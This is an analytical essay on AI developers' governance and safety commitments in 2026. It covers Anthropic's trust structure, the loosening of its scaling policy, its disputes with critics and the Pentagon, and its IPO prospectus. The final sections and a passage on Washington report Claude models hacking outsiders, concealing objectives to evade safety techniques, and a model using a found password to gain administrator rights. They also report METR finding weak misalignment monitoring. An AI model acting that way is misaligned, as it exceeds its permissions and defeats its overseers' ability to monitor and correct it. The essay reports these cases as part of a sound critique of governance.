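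There is some older evidence for such an override. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. loops found no such power in the pre-listing certificate and presumed that the mechanism was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The certificate required the Trust's own consent to convert its share into ordinary stock.

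If Mowshowitz is right, the employees would decide a serious dispute. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and some might defend the trustees. But they also own stock that would gain value if a new model succeeded. OpenAI's employees were in a similar position in 2023 and sided with Altman. Whatever their legal rights, Anthropic's founders could threaten to leave, which worked for Altman, and the trustees would have to be willing to run the company without them.

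The arrangement works much better when founders and trustees agree on a delay and investors object. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, according to Zinner, but their Class N shares carry no general votes. Both also supply it with computing power, and its suppliers' contracts include terms on when it can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these terms to influence a safety decision. Still, a long delay that reduced revenue would make Anthropic more dependent on companies whose influence its share structure was meant to limit.

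### Whether any of these bodies has blocked a profitable decision

There is no publicly known case of OpenAI's Foundation, its safety committee or Anthropic's Trust overruling management to stop a release or refuse a contract. OpenAI's board came closest in 2023, when it fired chief executive Sam Altman, but it did not block a product.

This is weaker evidence against the structures than it looks. A good committee might rarely use its veto, because managers who expect it to object may run extra tests before asking for approval. A committee that approves everything would leave the same public record. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the two kinds of committee apart by stating in its annual report how many releases the committee had delayed or changed, which would reveal few commercial secrets.

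Investors do not seem to expect Anthropic's trustees to interfere much. Before the listing, Axios suggested that the company's legal duty to balance profit against its mission might lead some investors to discount the stock. Investors still bought a record amount of it, and the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, 7% above the offer price. They may have expected growth to outweigh some costly delays, but they would presumably have wanted a lower price if they thought the trustees would often hold back Anthropic's best products.

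The clearest success for a legal structure meant to protect a mission is that OpenAI's nonprofit stayed in control. Two state attorneys general made the company abandon a plan that its board had approved and its investors had made financially attractive. They had the power to intervene because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic did not, so no public official has the same duty to defend its mission. Its protection depends on trustees who have not yet had to show in public that they would use their power against the founders.

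## Safety promises rewritten and revenue turned down, 2026

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee have some power to stop a model. In a frontier safety policy, a developer tries to set out in advance when it should stop itself. The policy names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon. It also names the safeguards a model needs beyond that threshold, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that keeps criminals from stealing the model. If a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer promises to pause training or delay the release. Keeping that promise can be expensive, because the company may have a finished product that it cannot sell under its own policy.

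### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and put Claude 2, then Anthropic's best model, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, or if access to it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

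Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to design the tests to detect warning signs at about a sixth of the dangerous level. For example, if models became dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests would detect warning signs from 100 units. If a model showed none at 99 units, Anthropic would test it again at 396, well before it reached 600.

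Anthropic presented the pause as firm. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of rules the company was "unilaterally adopting" and promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". In a footnote, the company rejected the excuse that a competitor was already doing something dangerous, writing that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe.

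Anthropic loosened the promise in stages. In October 2024 it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In the 2025 edition, it reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", which is close to the excuse it had rejected in 2023. If it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In May 2025, the month it first applied level 3 safeguards, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause.

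OpenAI and Google DeepMind had put similar exceptions in their own policies a year earlier. The table compares the texts.

| Policy | If a safeguard is missing | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Restrict release and pause training of stronger models | May lower its safeguards |
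| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Delay only in defined competitive situations, though it would "strongly consider" pausing in others | Need not follow its recommendations for the industry |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Hold back release, and for the most dangerous capabilities also restrict development | May adjust its requirements |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Hold back release until its governance body approves the safeguards | May make adoption depend on what others do |

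OpenAI attached the most conditions to its exception, though it judges for itself whether they are met. Before relaxing a requirement, it has to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

### The reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it is hard to know when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high, and stronger models were available before such studies finished. Governments had also been slower to act than Anthropic hoped. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone,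 since the research institute RAND had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

These are good reasons to rewrite the thresholds and safeguards, but they don't explain why Anthropic had to drop its commitment to pause. The 2025 rules already covered ambiguous test results, because they required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. A company can also still wait if it is unable to build a safeguard.

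Anthropic cited competition as its reason not to wait. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, also cited "heightened competition".

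A shortage of cash seems to have mattered less. Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases average about $3.7 billion a month, and the money it held in June 2026 would cover that for almost three years, though payments are uneven and the company has other costs. Stopping for a few months would therefore threaten its market position much more than its survival.

The argument about competition is serious because a pause by the most careful developer could send its customers and researchers to less careful ones and leave the world no safer. But every developer can make the same argument. If five companies each add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave eight of the ten points in place, and if all five continue for that reason, the full ten points remain.

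Anthropic promised to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. These can replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them.

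The first promise depends on Anthropic knowing that it is well ahead, which is hard to know because developers keep their best models private. The second could support a truce between careful companies, but one secretive or reckless competitor would stop it from applying. Anthropic has promised least for the most likely situation, a close race with at least one careless participant.

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. Some changes tightened it, such as giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to demand an outside review of a risk report. But in July Anthropic also decided that its research threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were greatly accelerating progress that would otherwise have slowed. Suppose effective compute normally grows ninefold a year but would have slowed to threefold without AI. If AI tools keep growth at ninefold, they contribute as much as another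 year of research at the slower rate, but the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, not AI keeping progress at its usual rate.

### Whether it broke a promise

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite negatively but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also saw a flaw in the old rules: if declaring a model dangerous triggers a ruinous pause, a company has a strong incentive not to declare it. The new policy requires a risk report every three to six months, in which Anthropic can call the risk high without automatically having to stop anything.

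That makes candour easier but less useful. A pause would have forced customers, investors and governments to notice, but a worrying report released with a new product would not. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could at least have promised a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, asked people to judge changes to such policies on their merits. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected revisions to be so contentious. He is right that a company should be able to correct a bad rule, but a promise to pause was valuable because it would be hard to abandon when it became inconvenient.

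In 2023 Anthropic called its policy unilateral and ruled out rivals' conduct as an excuse, which makes it difficult to accept some defenders' suggestion that the original policy never implied pausing alone. By 2026 the exception had been in a footnote for more than a year, so careful readers had some warning. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had nonetheless let people believe that the promise was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders considered the promise broken and now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety but do nothing that would interfere much with business.

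### Which rivals followed Anthropic

Anthropic counts the spread of safety policies as a success for the race to the top. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI did so in December 2023, three months later. Google DeepMind took eight months, publishing its policy in May 2024, just before an AI summit in Seoul where Google and 15 other companies promised governments they would write such policies. Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the deadline set in Seoul, though xAI's was only a draft. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

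The timing supports Anthropic's influence best in OpenAI's case. For the companies that waited until the Seoul deadline, government pressure is the simpler explanation. Anthropic took the framework from ARC Evals, a nonprofit testing group now called METR, and thanked it for substantial advice, so the idea was not Anthropic's alone. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, so the largest companies would now need a similar document regardless of what Anthropic did. But legislators drew on the voluntary policies when they wrote those rules, so Anthropic may have changed its rivals more by giving governments a policy to copy than by shaming other companies into copying it.

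Looser rules also spread among developers. Google DeepMind published its exceptions for careless rivals four months after Anthropic introduced its own, and OpenAI did so after six months. In 2025 Google DeepMind also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic adopted much the same distinction in 2026. Similar exceptions are as much evidence that developers copy one another as similar safeguards are.

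A developer can also have a safety policy that is weak. In July 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI scored developers' risk management and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. It rated none of them better than weak. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, which covers more than these policies, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, so it may grade harshly. Both ratings also predate Anthropic's rewrite. Still, they are consistent with Anthropic being narrowly ahead and no developer having made much progress.

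Filters against biological weapons are better evidence of a race to the top, because they cost money and can annoy customers. Anthropic introduced strict filters in May 2025. OpenAI added comparable protections that July, when it launched an agent that it thought might be able to help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI may not have been imitating Anthropic, since it had its own policy and test results to act on, but Anthropic had at least shown that a company could sell a model with such filters.

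### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive and one of its critics argued about the company's whole record. A federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to congressional offices leaked to the press. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. On 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic was still not "engaging with the heart" of the issue. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Calvin's core question as what Anthropic even is, and reproduces nine items that Calvin thought made it hard to answer.

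Four of them concerned growth:

- Anthropic had started a team to design its own chips.
- It had signed deals for $500 billion of computing power.
- Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.
- It was spending a massive amount of computing power on speeding up AI research.

Amodei replied on 21 October that these were ordinary business and predated his recent call for the industry to pace itself. The timing is a partial defense against the charge of hypocrisy. But Anthropic decides every week how much of its computing power to devote to accelerating AI research, and it could have changed that amount after his call.

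Calvin next raised the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which Anthropic uses to meet its legal obligations. He complained that the framework has no binding rules on models used only inside the company. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. The lack of binding rules matters because Anthropic expects early sabotage by misaligned models, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, to be most likely inside AI companies' own systems. Anthropic's risk reports cover some internal models, but they describe the danger and set no limit on it.

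The last three items concerned Anthropic's dealings with Washington. Anthropic had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later withdrew that position. After the White House announced its "SI Accords", Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also circulated the draft bill. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled all three better and took responsibility for them.

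The remark about second place is central to the disagreement. Amodei wrote that the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company applying them is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. Yet Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety measure that its rivals have copied most, when Claude was weaker than GPT-4. The company's best example of influence therefore does not show that it had to be first, though a leading position may still help in other ways, such as showing that a cautious release is affordable.

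Amodei then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. He argued that they far outweighed Calvin's nine. The amount a decision cost Anthropic doesn't measure how much it improved safety, so the two need to be judged separately for each decision.

### Holding back Mythos

In February 2026, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It made none generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use one. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

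Four months probably overstates the delay. Any new model needs some testing, and Anthropic did not give its partners access to Mythos Preview until April, so the extra caution may have accounted for about two months. If a general release would have added, say, $500 million a month in sales, the decision cost $1 billion over two months or $2 billion over four. The lost lead could have been worth more than those sales, because customers who adopt the best agent early may stay with it.

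The safety gain was time for defenders to repair software before attackers had an equally good tool. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. The head start was therefore temporary, though the repairs made during it remain in place.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to wait. If a customer had used Mythos for a major cyberattack, it would have been a disaster for a company preparing to list its shares, and having a model too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity. A large model is also expensive to serve, and Anthropic was still renting computing power at short notice months later. Mowshowitz believes that other considerations compelled Anthropic's decisions in several of the nine cases, though he doesn't regard any of them as a nefarious scheme. Even so, this is the strongest item on Amodei's list,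 because Anthropic held back a valuable product that it could have sold.

### Biology filters and Chinese customers

Anthropic's biology filters also block legitimate work. Amodei said that biologists joke about them and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against Anthropic. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that the filters account for close to 5% of the total cost of serving some models. For a model that costs $1 billion a year to serve, that would be about $50 million a year, not counting revenue lost when customers leave.

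He said Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. If so, the filters may have prevented something far worse than lost sales. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try another model, so the filters do the most good when Claude is clearly better at biology than any model without them. Anthropic has a business motive for the filters, since no company wants its product involved in an attack, but it is hard to see them as a way to increase revenue. They also hurt the public by slowing some of the medical research that Anthropic gives as a reason for building AI.

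In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Amodei later said this meant giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue. If the figure was $300 million, it was about 6.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

The safety argument for refusing Chinese-owned companies is that they may have to help the Chinese military or intelligence services. The refusal makes that harder, but these companies can use capable Chinese models instead, and their spending now supports Anthropic's competitors. The refusal also protects Anthropic's business, because Chinese developers have used Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic would probably have wanted to keep those developers out anyway, but it could have done so without refusing every Chinese-owned retailer and car maker.

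Amodei's support for export controls on advanced chips has a similar mix of motives. In July 2026 he declined to sign a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, organised the letter, and Google and OpenAI signed it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei instead wanted tighter chip controls, a crackdown on training models on rivals' outputs, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models. The first two would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while the tests would apply to Anthropic as well. His position strained Anthropic's relations with Nvidia, one of its investors.

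### The dispute with the Pentagon

The US military wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, the same week Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that in August a federal court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

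Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about one day's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The government's designation of the company as a security risk was much more dangerous, because other customers might avoid it as a supplier. Anthropic's executives told a court in March that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in sales that year. The company still warns in its stock-market filing that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation however the case ends. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the company as increasingly isolated in nearly every major policy fight.

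Anthropic also benefited commercially. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days, and the company gained a reputation for independence that helps it recruit. But it could hardly have planned on those benefits, and it kept to its position after the threat became serious. A profit-seeking company would be unlikely to choose such a fight with its own government for publicity.

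The effect of Anthropic's refusal on safety was smaller than the cost, because the Pentagon could still get AI from other suppliers. xAI had already accepted the lawful-use terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. After criticism, Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and added clearer language on surveillance. The publicity created by Anthropic's refusal probably made OpenAI's terms a little stricter.

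### The rest of the nine

Amodei's other four examples cost Anthropic less. The company supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular in Washington, and he said it had argued for a stronger version. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic already did, so it created more new work for some rivals than for Anthropic. Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* committed the company to policy positions but required little immediate spending. The gift of 5% of its shares is large, but it does more to raise the public's income than to make AI safer.

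The last example, Anthropic's long reports on its models and their risks, takes staff time and gives critics material to use against the company. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the leaked bill showed business interests prevailing over safety concerns. Critics can make this kind of argument partly because Anthropic has published so much about how dangerous it thinks AI will become.

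### Gulf money and hurried releases

Amodei's list leaves out cases in which Anthropic chose the money. In a memo that WIRED published in July 2025, he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, but the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and he wrote that it was "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without such money. He added that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and Abu Dhabi's MGX helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026.

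In the memo, Amodei distinguished between taking money from authoritarian governments and giving them control or building data centres on their territory, which he still opposed. That distinction is reasonable, because a small shareholder cannot steal a model. But he had previously argued that democracies must keep powerful AI out of such governments' hands, and he conceded that investors could gain a kind of soft power if the company came to expect their money. Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars from Chinese-owned customers but accepted far more Gulf capital, so it was more willing to give up money when doing so did not threaten its place at the frontier.

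Its competitors have a weaker record on testing and reporting, though they have also sometimes waited:

- OpenAI squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week in 2024, according to The Washington Post, and invited staff to a launch party before the results were in. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier. That summer, however, it twice delayed an open-weight model, the second time for more safety tests.
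- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google said it was honouring them. It had also dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance that February.
- xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final safety policy. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, days after an earlier Grok model had praised Hitler on X, and won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million the same month.

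When a safety report is late, customers start using the model before outsiders can check the company's safety claims. A late report does not mean that the company skipped the tests, and Google said it had done them. Anthropic has generally published its reports on the day of release, a modest but consistent advantage.

### Safety's share, and what METR found

None of these developers has published the share of its total spending that goes to safety. Amodei's 5% covers only the cost of running filters on some models. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected its security standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees to do security and related work. That is a substantial number of people, but they also protect trade secrets that any AI company would want to keep. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power remains the clearest promise of a share, and by most accounts the company did not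 keep it.

In October 2026 METR, the group whose ideas had shaped Anthropic's first policy, published a review of part of the company's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

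Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critic see that material and publish an unflattering opinion. The finding is still awkward for a company that says revenue pays for safety. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, each stronger model Anthropic sells reduces that protection, and the company's safeguards have to improve fast enough to compensate. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to stop if they did not, but the 2026 policy allows it to describe the risk in a report and continue if a less careful rival is close behind.

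## The pitch to stock-market investors in 2026

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the document a company gives people before they buy its shares, describes many of the same dangers as its risk reports. Investors can sue over errors in a prospectus, but if Anthropic misjudges a danger in a risk report, it mostly has to answer to its critics. Prospectuses grew out of the railway manias, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), and were meant to warn investors about how they could lose their money.

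### Why investors can sue over a prospectus

The prospectus makes up most of an S-1. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the new shares can recover losses if the S-1 contained an important falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they checked the facts with reasonable care. An investor misled by a pitch deck or blog post would generally have to prove that the company lied or was reckless, and that the investor relied on what it wrote.

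Suppose Anthropic had written in its S-1 that nobody had ever stolen one of its models, and this was false. An investor who bought at the offer price of $83 and sued when the shares were worth $50 could claim up to $33 a share, though Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that something else caused part of the fall. Across the whole $81.3 billion offering, a $33 fall in the share price comes to about $32 billion.

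This liability applies most strongly to plain statements of fact. Courts usually treat a phrase like "for the long-term benefit of humanity" as too vague to be false. Forecasts fall in between. Congress gave listed companies some protection for honest forecasts but excluded a company's first sale of shares to the public, so a company in Anthropic's position has good reason to make few predictions and attach warnings to them. The government does not vouch for any of these statements, and Anthropic had to state on the cover of its S-1 that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

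### Three developers approach the stock market

SpaceX, which owns xAI, was the first to make its pitch. It raised $75 billion in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and told investors that its total addressable market was $28.5 trillion a year. That is nearly a quarter of the world's economy, and rocket launches and satellite internet could supply only a small part of it, so most of it presumably comes from AI. Investors who want a stake in the rocket business have to pay for xAI as well. Two months later, Dina (2026) pointed out in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that the record estimate had not kept SpaceX's share price from falling.

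Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. In its notice to investors, Anthropic (2026) said that existing stockholders would supply fewer than 24 million of the 825 million shares on offer, so nearly all the money would go to the company. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary savers.

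OpenAI had also filed confidentially by June. A confidential filing lets a company discuss a draft with the regulator before the public sees it. OpenAI will probably list in 2027, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing (Parekh 2026). Until then, its pitch consists mainly of projections for private investors. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling them to expect more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030 and about $600 billion of spending on computing by then.

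OpenAI would have to multiply its sales by 5.6 from their annualised pace of $50 billion in November 2026 to meet its projection, and sales had not grown in the previous two months. A private investor who believed the projection would have trouble suing over it. If OpenAI repeats the projection in a prospectus, the company will also have to disclose any facts that make it doubtful.

### The $30 trillion market

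In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion a year. The report relied on people familiar with the plan and came two months before the public filing, so it is evidence of how Anthropic meant to present itself to investors but lacks the legal weight of a signed prospectus.

Software companies usually estimate their market from what customers already spend on software. Anthropic reportedly based its estimate on the value of all the work that AI models could do. The comparisons below use the sales figures that Dina and Nolan reported and the estimate of world wages that Mechanize used at its launch.

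| Yearly amount | Size | Compared with a $30 trillion market |
|---|---|---|
| World economy | $120 trillion | 4 times as large |
| World wages | $60 trillion | 2 times as large |
| Revenue of 191 listed US technology companies | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| Anthropic's reported sales goal for the end of the decade | nearly $200 billion | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026 | $65 billion | 0.2% |

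Fred Hickey, who writes a newsletter about technology shares, called the claim "nonsense" and noted that the US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. US output is an imperfect comparison, because Anthropic sells to much of the world. But claiming a market equal to half of all wages is still extraordinary, particularly for a company that does not sell to China.

The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki defended the method to Nolan. He argued that ordinary software made workers more productive but rarely took over a whole task, whereas Claude can write and review code from start to finish. The market for such products is therefore "essentially the labor market for that work output". The same reasoning applies to any product that an employer buys in place of someone's time.

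The difficulty is turning this work into revenue. Employers won't pay as much for an agent as for a person, because they would then have no reason to switch. Suppose an agent charges $20 for work that used to cost $100 in wages. If agents took over all $30 trillion of work at that price, their makers would collect $6 trillion. Lower prices would also increase demand, and if customers bought three times as much work, sales would reach $18 trillion. Competition would push revenue down. Brunicki himself expects specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems to put pressure on Anthropic's share.

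Earlier companies' claims about market size are little help in judging such numbers. When Uber listed in 2019, it claimed a market of $6 trillion by counting every mile that people travel in cars and on public transport. Wall Street considered the figure aggressive. Uber's revenue in 2024 was about $44 billion, or 0.7% of the market it had claimed, but it had still become a solid business. WeWork, which rented out office space, cited a $3 trillion market in an offering it had to abandon.

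Investors also don't need to believe in a $30 trillion market to buy Anthropic's shares. The company was worth more than $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). If it reaches $200 billion of annual sales and keeps a quarter of that as profit, those investors will have paid 26 times its yearly profit of $50 billion. That is a high price, but $200 billion is less than 1% of the market Anthropic reportedly described. The $30 trillion figure mainly helps to persuade people that sales will keep growing beyond $200 billion.

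Nolan compares the boom with the internet bubble. In October 1999, a group of 199 internet stocks was worth $450 billion, about 21 times its $21 billion in sales. Anthropic's ratio was about 19, based on its third-quarter sales pace. But Anthropic's operating loss that quarter was about 3 cents per dollar of sales, while the internet companies together lost about 30 cents.

Measuring the market in wages is awkward for a company with Anthropic's mission, because part of the commercial opportunity is pay that workers would lose. If customers pay Anthropic a quarter of the wages they save, $200 billion of sales from labour-replacing agents would correspond to $800 billion of wages, or ten million jobs at $80,000 each. The actual number of jobs replaced should be lower, because much of Anthropic's revenue will come from assisting workers or from work that nobody did before.

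### What the S-1 says about the business

The filing shows that Anthropic's costs have grown much more slowly than its sales. Parekh calculates that the company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when it made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million. Revenue from existing customers rose about ninefold in a year, based on the retention figure in 虎嗅's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the filing.

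The same document reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of that is an accounting loss that took no cash out of the company. Investors held notes and similar instruments that could convert into shares, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record a loss when these rose in value along with the company. Tangermann's description of Anthropic as "nowhere near profitable" is therefore too harsh, at least for its operations, which have stayed around break-even.

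Anthropic makes broader claims about the technology. *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Business Times, quotes a draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. In the draft, Anthropic writes that AI can "transform every sector of the global economy" and refers to "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings". The second phrase is unusual in a pitch to shareholders, and it is closely related to the worries about concentrated power that Anthropic raises elsewhere in the filing.

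Reuters found a paradox running through the draft. Anthropic argues that it must build more powerful AI to make AI safe, but also warns that more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology industry at the University of Washington, contrasted this with the dot-com companies, which "could promise big, safe growth".

### Safety as a mission, a selling point and a cost

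Anthropic presents safety as its purpose on the cover of its S-1. It says its status as a public benefit corporation is consistent with a commitment to safety and responsibility, and that it intends the Long-Term Benefit Trust to have trustees with "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Stating this as an intention helps protect Anthropic legally, since none of the current trustees comes from AI safety research.

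Safety also helps to sell the product. Daniela Amodei told WIRED in December 2025 that no customer asks for a less safe one. In the filing's discussion of the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic warns that customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, which implies that its reputation for trustworthiness brings in business.

The filing also presents safety as a cost to investors. Its cover refers readers to a section called "Risks Related to our Governance Structure", which describes the arrangement that Anthropic presents as a safeguard for humanity as a risk to shareholders. Mowshowitz discusses passages on this under the headings "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits" and "We're Too Safety", but still concludes that the company understates how much it would be willing to give up for safety.

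These accounts are not fully consistent. If caution always attracted customers, Anthropic would not need to warn investors about what it costs. By warning them, the company concedes that some safety decisions will lose money. The warning helps directors who want to make such decisions, because shareholders who bought after reading it will find it harder to claim they were misled when the company holds back a model.

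### Misaligned models, insurers and politicians

Anthropic spends about 94 pages on risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists what could go wrong. It warns that increasingly autonomous systems, including its own, could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". According to Nolan, the company says its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors' training.

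The company adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". METR, an outside critic, found that Anthropic could not confidently rule out misalignment, but here the company itself tells its shareholders that the measurements may get worse.

Anthropic kept revising its prospectus. 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, compared the versions of 2 and 10 November and found that the later one reordered the risks and disclosed that a model had used a password it found to get administrator rights. Disclosing such an incident is partly self-protection, because a federal appeals court held in 2021 that investors could sue Alphabet for presenting a security risk as hypothetical when it had already materialised.

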